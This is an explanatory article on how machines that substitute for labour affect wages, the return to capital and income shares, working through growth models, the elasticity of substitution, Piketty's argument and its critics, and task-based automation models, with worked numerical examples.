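# How machines that can replace workers change wages, the return to capital, and inequality

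## How income is divided between workers and owners of capital

Income from production is divided between people who work and people who own capital, which includes buildings, machines, software and other durable things used to make goods and services. Economists call this split the functional distribution of income. They explain it using growth theory, which studies why output per person rises over decades, and now use the same theory to ask what would happen if machines could do most or all human work. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed models of that case in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. They concluded that full automation of production would drastically lower labour's share of income, while wages might rise or fall. Wages can rise while labour's share falls if total income grows faster than total wages.

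### What workers and machines earn

In a simple model, an economy makes a single product, which people can either consume or use as machines. L workers with K machines produce Y units a year. For example, 100 workers with 100 machines make 300 units. The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more worker, with the number of machines unchanged. The marginal product of capital is the extra output from one more machine, with the number of workers unchanged.

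Under competition, the wage equals the marginal product of labour, which is the output that one more worker adds. An employer who paid less would lose workers to a rival who could offer a little more and still gain, and no employer will knowingly pay more than a worker adds. By the same reasoning, the rental rate, which is what a machine earns in a year, equals the marginal product of capital. The labour share is total wages divided by output, and the capital share is total rentals divided by output.

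It isn't obvious that payments set in this way add up to exactly what the economy has produced. They do if production has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. Increase both inputs by one per cent, and output must rise by one per cent. Part of that rise comes from the extra machines (one per cent of K, times the marginal product of capital) and the rest from the extra workers (one per cent of L, times the marginal product of labour). Multiply everything by a hundred and the result is

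Y = (marginal product of capital × K) + (marginal product of labour × L).

The payments to workers and owners of capital add up exactly to total output. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land, then doubling only workers and machines less than doubles output, and what remains after paying workers and owners of capital goes to landowners as rent.

The interest rate, which is the yearly return on money, differs from the rental rate. Robert Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956) derives the link between them from the choice between lending money and using it to buy a machine, rent it out for a while and sell it. Both must earn the same return, or everyone would choose the better one. Suppose a machine costs £1,000, rents for £150 a year and loses £50 a year to wear. If machine prices are steady, the owner earns 10 per cent, and so must a lender.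 If new machines get 4 per cent cheaper every year, the owner also loses about that much on resale, and the return falls to about 6 per cent.

### Doubling the machines

To calculate marginal products one needs a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The usual first choice is the Cobb-Douglas function, here with a capital share of one third:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

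A stands for technology, so a higher A means more output from the same inputs. The exponents sum to one, which gives constant returns to scale. The marginal product of capital is one third of output per machine, and the marginal product of labour is two thirds of output per worker. The income shares of capital and labour therefore equal their exponents, whatever the values of K, L and A.

With A = 3, the formula reproduces the economy of 100 workers, 100 machines and 300 units of output. Each worker earns 2 and each machine rents for 1. If the number of machines doubles to 200, output is multiplied by the cube root of two, about 1.26, and rises to 378. The wage also rises by 26 per cent, to 2.52. The rental rate falls to 0.63, but there are twice as many machines, so their owners collect 126 instead of 100, also 26 per cent more. Labour still receives two thirds of income and capital one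 third.

This exact offset is a special property of the Cobb-Douglas formula. In general, whether a fall in the rental rate outweighs the growth in the number of machines depends on how easily firms can use one input in place of the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is one in the Cobb-Douglas formula.

### Why saving alone cannot raise wages for ever

The second hundred machines added 78 units of output, or 0.78 each. Two hundred more would add 98, or about half a unit each. With a fixed number of workers, each further machine adds less than the one before, a pattern called diminishing returns.

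Solow built his growth model on this property. People save a fixed fraction s of output and turn it into machines, while the workforce grows at a rate n. Write k for machines per worker and f(k) for output per worker. Then

change in k = s × f(k) − n × k.

Saving adds s × f(k) machines per worker each year, and equipping new workers takes n × k. When machines are scarce, saving adds more than new workers need, so k rises. But f(k) grows more and more slowly as k rises, while n × k grows in proportion to k, so k eventually settles where s × f(k) equals n × k. Output per worker and the wage then stop growing.

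Trevor Swan's *Economic Growth and Capital Accumulation* (1956) described the same mechanism and put figures on it. In his example, capital receives 40 per cent of income, the workforce grows by 1 per cent a year, and a thrift campaign raises saving from 5 to 10 per cent of output. Growth at first rises by only 0.4 percentage points, then gradually returns to its original rate. The return on capital eventually falls from 8 to 4 per cent, and Swan's formulas imply a one-time wage gain of about 59 per cent. Labour's share of income stays at 60 per cent throughout.

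In this model, lasting wage growth comes only from technology. If technology, A, grows by 1 per cent a year and capital's share is one third, the wage eventually grows by 1.5 per cent a year, because better technology also raises saving, which adds more machines.

Under competition, constant returns to scale and unchanged technology, more capital can never lower the wage, whether or not the production function is Cobb-Douglas. *Capital and Wages* (Acemoglu 2024) gives a short proof. The wage equals output per worker minus the rental on the capital each worker uses: w = f(k) − k × f′(k), where k is capital per worker and f′(k) is the marginal product of capital. An additional machine adds f′(k) to output, and its owner receives the same amount in rental, so this alone doesn't change the wage. But the additional machine also lowers the rental on all the machines already in use, and the income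 their owners lose goes to workers. The wage stays the same only if returns to capital don't diminish at all.

This result depends largely on the condition about technology. Acemoglu shows that the wage can fall if abundant capital leads firms to adopt methods that need fewer workers.

### Kaldor's stable shares

A formula with constant shares is a good guide only if actual shares are fairly stable. Nicholas Kaldor, a Cambridge economist, proposed in 1961 that they were. The "stylized facts" he thought any theory of growth should explain included a steady rate of profit, a steady ratio of capital to output, and steady shares of profits and wages in income. People often forget that he limited the claim about shares to countries and periods in which investment was a constant fraction of output.

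Kaldor was describing the world before 1950 and, as Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019) point out in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, presented no systematic evidence. They checked his list against American and British data from after the Second World War. The flat trend lines in their American charts put the gross return on capital at 11.1 per cent and the capital stock at 2.89 times yearly output. Multiplying the two gives a capital share of 32 per cent, which matches a labour share of 68 per cent. The American labour share swung widely but had no trend before 1990, and has been lower since. In Britain it fell in the 1970s and 1980s and then returned to about two thirds.

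Kraemer (2010) finds that income shares have fluctuated so much over the long run that constancy is an invalid, or at least highly questionable, assumption for the major theories of growth and distribution. Much of the disagreement over whether shares are constant is about how large a fluctuation one may ignore. Shares have been roughly stable for some decades in some countries. This is enough to explain why Cobb-Douglas became the standard starting point, but it does not guarantee that shares would remain stable under a very different technology.

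### Three quantities that can move apart

If everyone works, the average wage equals labour's share of income times output per worker. So when output per worker triples and labour's share halves, the average wage rises by half. The table shows an example with 100 people who all do the same job, before and after a new technology arrives, under two patterns of ownership.

| | Output per worker | Labour share | Wage | Owners of the machines | Yearly income per person |
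|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 2/3 | 2 | all 100, equally | 3 for everyone |
| Before | 3 | 2/3 | 2 | 10 people | 2 for ninety, 12 for ten |
| After | 9 | 1/3 | 3 | all 100, equally | 9 for everyone |
| After | 9 | 1/3 | 3 | 10 people | 3 for ninety, 63 for ten |

In both "after" rows the wage is higher and labour's share is lower. Someone who lives on wages alone is 50 per cent better off than before. Whether that person is also rich, or has fallen far behind a neighbour, depends on who owns the machines. Ownership can't be worked out from the wage or labour's share.

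The wage can also fall while labour's share rises. In an example Solow worked out with another production function, faster growth of the workforce has this effect because so many more people are earning the wage.

### Ricardo on machinery

The question of whether machines can hurt workers as a class is much older than growth theory. David Ricardo, the leading economist of early nineteenth-century Britain, at first thought they could not, and he dismissed such fears in testimony to Parliament in 1819, as Krugman recounts in *Technology, Capital and Skills* (2026). He reasoned that capital does not vanish when a machine displaces a worker. If the same workers could make four times as many stockings, and people wanted only twice as many, some stocking makers would lose their jobs. But the capital that used to employ them would still exist, and its owner would hire them to make something else.

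Two years later Ricardo retracted this. The third edition of his *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* added a chapter on machinery, in which he called the substitution of machines for labour "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers".

Ricardo gives the example of a capitalist who farms and makes necessities. He has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on wages. His workers produce goods worth £15,000 a year, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000 for him to consume. One year he sets half of his workers to build a machine, and he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of food and necessities. After he takes his usual £2,000, £5,500 remains to pay wages. His capital is still £20,000 and his profit is still £2,000, but he can now employ well under half of his former workforce. Ricardo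 thought he had been wrong to assume that whenever the income of landlords and capitalists grows, the total product, which workers live on, must grow too.

Ricardo's example does not explain why the capitalist would build a machine that gains him nothing. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, reconstruct assumptions under which the numbers are consistent. In their version, the machine works only on land better than the worst land in use. The capitalist expects an extra profit, but once the machine is in place, the owners of that land take the gain as higher rent. They also find that the harm to workers depends on what landlords do with the extra rent. If the extra rent exceeds £8,250 a year and landlords spend it on a luxury that takes only labour to make, total employment ends up higher than before the machine.

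Ricardo added large qualifications. He noted that inventions arrive gradually, that cheaper goods make it easier to save, and that new savings employ more people. He also thought that every class gains if the total product does not shrink, which is more optimistic than later theory supports. Krugman describes Ricardo's case as "capital-biased technological change", which raises demand for capital, reduces demand for labour, and can lower wages even while total output grows. If a new method raises the output of the 100 workers in the earlier example from 300 to 400 but cuts labour's share from two thirds to one third, their wage falls from 2 each to 1.33. This does not contradict Acemoglu's proof, because here the technology has changed.

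Researchers still dispute whether Ricardo was right about his own time, partly because the data are thin. Fiaschi and Signorino (2024) study what historians call the "Engels' pause", a long stretch of the Industrial Revolution in which output per worker rose but wages did not. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think the automation of textiles probably changed Ricardo's mind. Cotton grew into one of Britain's largest industries, yet the real wages of cotton weavers did not rise for decades.

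The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell disputed the logic of Ricardo's chapter on machinery, holding that in an efficient economy a worthwhile invention could not reduce total output. *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (Samuelson, 1988) showed that it could, using the example of a robot that "lasts one period and can do exactly the work of one man" (quoted in Hoon, *Growth Effects of Additive and Multiplicative Robots alongside Conventional Machines*, 2019). Samuelson kept Ricardo's assumption that population grows or shrinks until wages return to subsistence. Under that assumption, the robot raises rent and interest but reduces the number of workers, and total output falls because total wages fall by more than rent and interest rise. Population does not respond to wages this way in any rich country today, so the proof supports Ricardo's reasoning but is not a forecast of modern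 wages.

Ricardo opposed discouraging the use of machinery because capital would then go abroad and take all its demand for labour with it. Capital kept at home would always employ somebody, he argued, because "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men" and building it also takes labour. Robots also weaken this reassurance, to the extent that they can do this work themselves.

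## How easily capital replaces labour, and why this decides their shares

Ricardo's last reassurance, that machines need people to work them, is a claim about how far capital can replace labour. If every machine needs its own operator, a hundred workers gain little from having more than a hundred machines, but if machines run themselves, the thousandth can be as useful as the first. The Cobb-Douglas function cannot represent this difference because it fixes the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, at one.

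The elasticity, σ, measures how much firms change their mix of capital and labour when the relative price of the two changes. Suppose wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the rental rate on machines. If σ is 0.5, firms use about 5 per cent more capital per worker. This only partly offsets the higher wages, so labour's share of costs rises. If σ is 2, firms use about 20 per cent more capital per worker, and labour's share falls. If σ is 1, the two changes cancel and the shares stay the same, as in the Cobb-Douglas formula. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, trace the idea to John Hicks in 1932 and, independently, Joan Robinson in 1933.

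### A formula in which σ can vary

The usual formula that allows other values of σ is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. Solow introduced it in 1956 and Kenneth Arrow and colleagues popularised it five years later:

Y = A × [a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The parameter a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of capital. As σ approaches one, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function with exponents a and 1 − a. As σ grows without limit, it becomes a weighted sum of capital and labour, which are then perfect substitutes. As σ approaches zero, capital and labour become useful only in fixed proportions, as when each machine needs one operator.

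Differentiating the formula gives the marginal products, and so what a machine and a worker earn:

rental rate = a × A^((σ−1)/σ) × (Y/K)^(1/σ)

wage = (1 − a) × A^((σ−1)/σ) × (Y/L)^(1/σ)

Divide the rental rate by the wage, and both A and Y drop out. Multiply the result by K/L, and it becomes the ratio of what all machines earn to what all workers earn:

capital income / labour income = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

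When σ is above 1, the exponent is positive, so more capital per worker raises capital's share, and economists call the inputs gross substitutes. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so more capital per worker lowers capital's share, and the inputs are gross complements. For example, if σ is 0.5 and the number of machines doubles, the rental rate falls to a quarter of its former level relative to the wage. Since there are twice as many machines, capital's total income halves relative to labour's.

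### Ten times the capital

In the earlier example of an economy with 100 workers and 100 machines, suppose the number of machines rises to 1,000 while technology and the workforce stay the same. Each row below uses the CES formula with A = 3 and a = 1/3, so the rows have the same starting point and differ only in σ.

| σ | Output | Capital share | Wage | Wage multiplied by | Rental rate | Total income of machine owners |
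|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 300 | 33% | 2.00 | | 1.00 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 429 | 5% | 4.08 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 1 | 646 | 33% | 4.31 | 2.2 | 0.22 | 215 |
| 2 | 888 | 61% | 3.44 | 1.7 | 0.54 | 544 |
| Perfect substitutes | 1,200 | 83% | 2.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1,000 |

At σ = 0.5, the owners end up with ten times as many machines but only a fifth of their earlier income. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, compare them to people who own all the wells in a desert. Any one owner gains by digging another well, but if they all dig until water is plentiful, the price collapses and the gains go to everyone who drinks. In the CES formula, adding machines reduces the owners' total income whenever σ is lower than labour's share of income. If σ is between labour's share and one, their total income rises, but more slowly than output.

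The wage gain is largest in the middle of the table. When substitution is hard, extra machines add little output, so workers have little to gain. Easier substitution lets extra machines add much more output, but their owners keep most of it. With technology fixed, the wage is proportional to output per worker raised to the power 1/σ. If more capital raises output per worker by 1 per cent, the wage therefore rises by 2 per cent at σ = 0.5 but by only half a per cent at σ = 2. Workers do worst when machines are perfect substitutes for them, because the wage does not rise at all while capital's share climbs to 83 per cent.

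So in this two-input model, more capital never lowers wages, whatever happens to the shares. Acemoglu proves this more generally. Trammell and Korinek liken the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as natives, wages are unchanged once the economy has built enough equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, natives in some occupations may lose, but natives' total wages rise. Wages can fall in models that add a fixed factor, such as land, or a technology that draws equipment away from workers.

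### Growth from capital alone

Solow's conclusion that saving alone cannot raise wages for ever depends on σ. With no workers, the CES formula gives zero output if σ is 1 or less. If σ is above 1, machines can produce something without workers, and output per unit of capital is A × a^(σ/(σ−1)). Output per unit of capital never falls below this level, however much capital the economy has. If the level is high enough, capital can keep accumulating for ever without any improvement in technology.

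Suppose the capital stock is worth three years of output, capital earns a third of income, and σ is 2. The floor is then one twenty-seventh, or 3.7 per cent, of the capital stock a year. If the workforce grows by 1 per cent a year and machines never wear out, capital per worker grows for ever only if people save more than 27 per cent of output. Wear raises this threshold, and more productive machines lower it. Raval (2019), in *What's Wrong with Capital in the Twenty-First Century's Model?*, reports the general result, which Olivier de La Grandville proved in 1989. If σ is above some value greater than one, a high enough saving rate sustains growth. The required rate rises with population growth and falls as σ rises.

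The elasticity also has to stay above one as capital accumulates. Machines might replace people easily at first, while there are obvious jobs for them, and much less easily later. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, adds that savers want a net return of 3 to 5 per cent a year before they will put off consumption. For capital to grow without limit, its return after subtracting wear must stay above that level however large the capital stock becomes. In the example it would not, because the return approaches 3.7 per cent even before wear is subtracted. Capital's share would rise for a time and then settle well short of 100 per cent.

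Where these conditions do hold, the economy grows by using machines to build more machines, and an improvement that lets each machine build more of them permanently raises the growth rate. In Solow's model, by contrast, a single improvement raises the level of output, and growth then returns to its old rate.

### Piketty's account of the past

Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014) argued that σ has already been above one for a long time. Piketty predicted that slower economic growth would raise capital's share of income. In his model, capital accumulates until its ratio to yearly income equals the saving rate divided by the growth rate. With saving of 12 per cent, in Raval's example, a fall in growth from 3 to 1 per cent raises the capital stock from 4 to 12 years of income. (Per Krusell and Anthony Smith objected that the rise would be smaller under more usual assumptions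 about saving.)

How the extra capital changes its owners' share then depends on σ. Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, shows that when the ratio of capital to output rises by 1 per cent, capital's share changes by (1 − 1/σ) per cent. Tripling the ratio therefore multiplies capital's share by about 1.44 if σ is 1.5, but cuts it to a third of its original level if σ is 0.5.

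Piketty inferred σ from the history of France, Germany, Britain and the United States, where both the capital-income ratio and capital's share of income fell in the first half of the twentieth century and rose after 1980. He assumed that the changes in the ratio caused the changes in the share, and concluded that σ was between 1.3 and 1.6. Raval confirmed the calculation by fitting the same relation to data for the four countries, which gave 1.34.

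The first problem is that Piketty measured capital at market value, which can change even when the capital itself does not. If a factory's owners fear the state may seize it, its market value falls, but it has the same machines and makes the same goods. When Raval took capital gains out of the figures, the U-shape in the capital-income ratio disappeared in all four countries. In the three European ones, the ratio rose between 1910 and 1950 while capital's share was falling. The adjusted series is also imperfect, because the correction removes patents and brands, which are real capital. But Rognlie (2014) had already pointed out that rising prices were the main reason the ratio rose, and we cannot use a higher price for the same houses and factories to work out how fast returns fall when there are more of them.

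Much of the rise was in housing. In the seven largest rich economies, according to Rognlie, net capital income from housing grew from about 3 per cent of private-sector income in 1950 to nearly 10 per cent by 2010. The share from all other capital fell until the 1970s and then recovered, but not to its 1950s level. Some of the housing income is rent that statisticians impute to people who live in their own homes. Rognlie argues that land became scarcer and building more expensive, so rents rose by more than enough to offset the reduced supply of housing. On this account, capital's share rose because one kind of capital was scarce, whereas Piketty's mechanism depends on capital being abundant.

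Solow (2016), commenting on Rognlie's paper, observed that national accounts can treat housing as production that uses a lot of capital and hardly any labour. He thought this missed the deeper question of how strongly returns to capital diminish. By 2016 Piketty favoured a model with several sectors, in which property prices play a large part.

Depreciation further raises the gross σ needed for capital's net share to rise with accumulation. Rognlie prefers net income for questions about distribution, because people can consume only what is left after replacing worn-out capital. Piketty's σ is also a net figure, but most other estimates are gross. The same extra capital implies a lower σ in net terms because it reduces the net return by a larger proportion. For example, if more capital lowers the gross return from 10 to 9 per cent and depreciation takes 5 points, the gross return falls by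 a tenth, while the net return falls from 5 to 4 per cent, or by a fifth. Using American figures for 1970 to 2010, Raval converts Piketty's range of 1.3 to 1.6 into 1.7 to 2.1 in gross terms. By the same conversion, capital's net share rises with accumulation only if the gross elasticity exceeds about 1.3.

This matters a good deal for short-lived capital. In Rognlie's example of an industry that runs on software, gross capital income can be a large part of revenue while the net return is small, because much of the money pays the engineers who keep replacing the software.

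Trammell and Patel expect AI to make Piketty's assumption true in future, but they collect several more reasons to think it was false in the past. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker have tended to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also mostly looked for ways to save labour, when they should have concentrated on improving capital if it had been a good replacement for labour. With a hundred workers and a thousand robots that can do the same job, making the robots 1 per cent better is worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 per cent better.

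Another of their arguments seems weaker. They reason that if σ were above one, technical advances would have kept raising the growth rate, whereas growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady. But Raval notes that even with σ at 1.6, the top of Piketty's range, growth from capital alone would require substantially more saving and slower population growth. So steady growth is evidence against a very high σ, but not against 1.6.

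Mid-century Britain and France remain a problem for Piketty's critics. Capital was low relative to income there by his measure, and its share was low too. If capital and labour were gross complements, the share should have been high. Trammell and Patel reasonably suggest that heavy regulation of capital, or a change in what people bought, could account for this, but they have not tested either explanation. On balance the case against Piketty's σ is strong, mainly because he infers it from asset prices and nearly every other method gives a lower figure. In *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later* (2025), Piketty attributes inequality mostly to politics and institutions and does not return to the elasticity.

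### Estimating σ

To infer σ from history, economists have to separate the effect of more capital from the effect of new technology. Suppose capital per worker doubles and capital's share stays at one third. If technology has not changed, σ equals one. But if new technology has also doubled what each worker can do, capital has only kept pace with effective labour, and the share would have stayed at one third whatever σ was. Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved in 1978 that σ cannot be inferred from a time series of output, inputs and marginal products alone, as Oberfield and Raval (2021) explain in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*. Economists must also make an assumption about technology, or find changes in wages or machine prices that are unrelated to technology.

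Estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, can depend heavily on what the researcher assumes about technology. Raval estimated σ for American manufacturing between 1970 and 2010. When he assumed that technology favoured neither capital nor labour, he got 1.9, close to Piketty's range in gross terms. When he allowed for a steady trend in favour of one of them, the estimate fell to 0.56, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.05 to 1.07. When he allowed the trend to change over time, he got 0.69.

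Oberfield and Raval avoid the problem by comparing factories at a single point in time. Wages differ persistently between American localities, so they examined how much more capital, relative to labour, factories use where wages are higher. Unusual technology in a place's factories might itself raise wages there, which would bias the comparison. They therefore used only wage differences with other causes, such as a pleasant climate that attracts workers, or local demand for labour from other industries. For a single factory, they estimated σ at roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

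The figure for a whole economy is higher. When wages rise, factories that rely on machines gain a cost advantage and take customers from factories that rely on people, so the economy shifts towards capital even if no factory changes its methods. In the simplest version of their model,

aggregate σ = (1 − χ) × factory σ + χ × ε

where ε is the elasticity of demand, which measures how readily customers switch between producers when prices change. The index χ measures how much factories differ in their use of capital. It is 0 if they all use the same mix and 1 if some use only machines and the rest only people. With a factory σ of 0.4, a demand elasticity of 2 and χ = 0.1, the aggregate is 0.56. Oberfield and Raval's full estimate for American manufacturing is 0.5 to 0.7, and about a third of the substitution comes from customers moving between factories.

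*The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2013) gives the best-known recent estimate of σ above one. It compares long-run trends across 59 countries between 1975 and 2012, using the price of investment goods such as machinery as a guide to the rental rate. Labour's share tended to fall most in countries where investment goods became cheaper fastest, which implies a σ of about 1.25. Worldwide, the price of investment goods fell by 25 per cent relative to consumer goods. With a σ of 1.25, that explains roughly half of the 5-percentage-point fall in labour's share.

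The advantage of this design is that trends over decades leave firms time to adjust. Its weakness is that countries differ in other ways. If technology that makes capital more productive spread fastest where machine prices fell fastest, the estimate would be too high. Karabarbounis and Neiman checked for this, using growth in overall productivity as a guide, and put the possible bias below 0.05. They also allowed for changes in profit margins and in workers' skills, with little effect. Raval is not convinced, because most countries import nearly all their capital goods. Machines may therefore have become cheaper where trade barriers came down, and freer trade can lower labour's share in other ways. Allowing for slow adjustment also does not always push σ above one. Robert Chirinko and Debdulal Mallick isolated long-run changes in the cost of capital across American industries and estimated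 σ at 0.40 to 0.65.

In *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. They put the long-run elasticity for the American economy between 0.45 and 0.87 and rejected a value of one. They also found that estimates differ mainly because researchers model technical change differently, which is consistent with Raval's three results for manufacturing.

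Gechert and colleagues gathered 3,186 estimates of σ from 121 studies of many countries. The average is 0.9, close enough to one for Cobb-Douglas to look like a fair approximation, but they argue that selective publication has inflated it. Researchers who get a negative σ know that something is wrong and try another specification, but they may see nothing odd in a σ of 2 produced by an equally large error, and publish it. If this happens often, imprecise studies should report higher values than precise ones, and they do. Extrapolating to a perfectly precise study lowers the average to about 0.5, and several other corrections give values between 0.43 and 0.55.

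Gechert and colleagues then give more weight to the study designs they trust most, which compare industries instead of countries and use data on the cost of capital as well as wages. This lowers their estimate of σ to 0.3, with an upper limit of 0.6. They acknowledge that the choice of best practice is subjective. Their collection also mixes estimates for single industries with estimates for whole economies, which have more ways to substitute between capital and labour. The range of Knoblach and colleagues is therefore probably the better guide to how accumulation affects national income shares. On either estimate, σ has most likely been below one, so more capital has by itself tended to raise labour's share.

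### Machines that do new kinds of work

All these estimates describe how firms chose among existing production methods, given how much capital they had. We cannot infer from them what σ would be for machines that do work no machine has done before. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, σ changes abruptly without any new invention at the time.

Production in the model is Cobb-Douglas in equipment and labour, with capital's share set at one third. Robots that can do everything a worker does already exist, but they are expensive. A robot earns a worker's wage, while the same money spent on equipment earns the going return on capital. With these shares, the robot is the better investment only once equipment per worker is worth more than half the price of a robot. Until then nobody builds robots, and an economist who measured the elasticity of substitution, σ, would correctly find that it was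 one. Once capital accumulation and rising wages take the economy past this threshold, savings also go into robots that add to the workforce, and capital and labour become perfect substitutes at the margin. More capital then stops raising the wage, and labour's share falls towards zero. Nobody could have predicted this change from earlier data on income shares, however much they had.

Under Oberfield and Raval's formula, σ could also rise if firms came to differ more in how they combine machines and people. Their aggregate figure is low partly because American factories do not differ much in this respect. Indian factories differ far more, and Raval reports that the same factory and demand elasticities imply an aggregate σ of 1.1 there. If some firms came to operate with almost no workers while others still relied on people, χ would approach 1, and the aggregate σ would approach the elasticity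 of demand, which is above one in their model. Capital and labour would then be gross substitutes for the economy as a whole, even if no firm found it easier to swap one for the other.

Piketty argued that σ has risen over the centuries, since most capital used to be farmland, which replaces labour less easily than modern capital does. Oberfield and Raval provide the most direct modern evidence against a continuing rise, finding that σ in American manufacturing fell slightly between 1972 and 2007. But their finding covers only factories, in a period when machines could do few of the jobs people did elsewhere, and how far a machine can replace a person varies by task.

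## Automation one task at a time

A welding robot can fully replace a person at welding a car door, but it can't design the car or order the parts. A single elasticity of substitution for the whole economy hides this difference. The task model instead divides production into many tasks. A machine that can do a task at all is a perfect substitute for a person at that task, but the tasks themselves are limited substitutes for one another, because a car needs both welding and design.

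Joseph Zeira built an early growth model of this kind in 1998, and *The Race Between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017) developed a more general version. It orders tasks by how large an advantage people have over machines, from smallest to largest. (Robin Hanson had used a similar range of jobs in 2001.) Machines can do the tasks up to a point set by technology, and for those tasks firms use machines or workers, whichever are cheaper. Automation moves that point further along, so machines take over tasks people used to do. New tasks appear at the other end, where people's advantage is greatest, and each replaces an old task at the machines' end.

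### From 70 per cent of tasks to 60

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, as in the Cobb-Douglas function, and all tasks are equally important. Each task then always receives the same share of spending, so labour's share of income equals the fraction of tasks that people do. If automation reduces this fraction from 70 to 60 per cent, labour's share also falls from 70 to 60 per cent. The average wage is labour's share times output per worker, so

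new wage / old wage = (0.60 / 0.70) × (new output per worker / old output per worker).

If output stayed the same, the wage would fall by 14.3 per cent. The wage rises only if output per worker rises by more than 16.7 per cent, because 0.70/0.60 is 1.167.

Economists call the first factor the displacement effect, in which the same number of workers now share fewer tasks. The second is the productivity effect, in which cheaper tasks raise output, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do.

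The size of the productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the machines are than workers, and on whether the economy has had time to build more machines. The table shows the effect of both in this example. In the "same machines" columns, the existing stock has to cover more tasks. In the last two columns, investors have added machines until the rental rate is back at its old level.

| Cost of a task done by people, relative to machines, before automation | Output per worker, same machines | Wage, same machines | Output per worker, more machines | Wage, more machines |
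|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | +5% | −10% | +31% | +12% |
| 4 times | +12% | −4% | +47% | +26% |
| 10 times | +23% | +5% | +71% | +47% |

People lose the same number of tasks in every row, but wages do worst where machines save least. With the stock of machines fixed, wages rise only if people originally cost at least about six times as much as machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation with small savings "so-so" technology. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, points out that if farm machinery had been only slightly better than farm labourers, they would still have lost their jobs, but food would have cost nearly as much as before. He therefore thinks workers should hope that AI is far better than people at whatever it takes over. He expects the savings to be large, mainly because computers are fast and electricity costs much less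 than wages.

Wages rise in every row once machines have accumulated. Restrepo (2023) shows in *Automation* that the average wage rises in general if markets are competitive, returns to scale are constant and investors supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return. With a single kind of worker, a small step of automation raises the average wage by the fraction of people's tasks that machines take over, times the proportional cost saving on those tasks. If machines take over 1 per cent of people's tasks and do them 30 per cent more cheaply, the average wage rises by 0.3 per cent.

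That gain is small compared with what the displaced workers may lose. In Restrepo's model, a group's real wage falls only if the savings are small and its members cannot easily move to other tasks. If they can move by accepting a small pay cut, other workers share the loss, and all wages rise together. Jones recalls that English farm labourers rioted in 1830 against threshing machines, which had taken their winter work, and that places with more other jobs had few riots or none.

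The task model also explains how labour's share can fall even if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is below one. In that case, adding machines to tasks they already do raises labour's share, but automation moves tasks from workers to machines. Restrepo shows that, at given wages, automation lowers labour's share in the firms that adopt it, whatever σ is. If tasks are complements, the newly automated ones become a smaller part of costs, but this offsets only part of the displacement of labour. Low estimates of σ therefore do not rule out a fall in labour's share.

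### New tasks

Automation alone would reduce the fraction of tasks people do with each new machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argue in *Automation and New Tasks* that new tasks have prevented this, through what they call the reinstatement effect. Railways replaced the stagecoach, for example, but they needed engineers, repairmen, conductors and back-office staff. In the example above, enough new tasks to bring the human-done fraction back from 60 to 70 per cent would also restore labour's share, and the whole gain in output per worker would then go into wages.

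Acemoglu and Restrepo use job titles that did not exist before as evidence of new tasks. About 70 per cent of American software developers in 2000 had such a title, and "management analyst" was a new one in 1980. Occupations where the share of new titles in 1980 was 10 percentage points higher grew 0.41 per cent a year faster until 2015. They calculate that this extra growth accounts for about 60 per cent of the roughly 50 million jobs added over the period. This may overstate the effect of new tasks, because an occupation that is already growing for other reasons is also likely to acquire new titles.

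The economist Wassily Leontief feared that machines would make workers redundant, as they had made horses redundant early in the twentieth century. Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that people, unlike horses, have an advantage in new and more complex tasks. In their full model, where firms choose what to invent, automation can be self-correcting. When automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, it lowers the cost of producing with labour relative to capital. Firms then gain less from automating another task and more from inventing new ones for people.

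The correction does not always restore labour's share. If automation outpaced the creation of new tasks because of a chance series of inventions, labour's share returns to its old level. If automating has become permanently easier relative to creating new tasks, labour's share settles at a lower level. And if capital is cheap enough relative to labour in the long run, nobody has enough incentive to create new tasks, and the economy becomes fully automated, which is Leontief's outcome.

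In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that can do every task people can), Korinek and Suh (2024) question whether new tasks are really new. They break work down into "atomistic" tasks close to basic functions of the brain. Writing prompts for an AI system is a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the result and judging it, all of which people did long before. On this view, a machine that can do all the old atomistic tasks can also do any new job made from them, so a new job protects workers only while at least one of its atomistic tasks remains difficult for machines.

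### Bottlenecks

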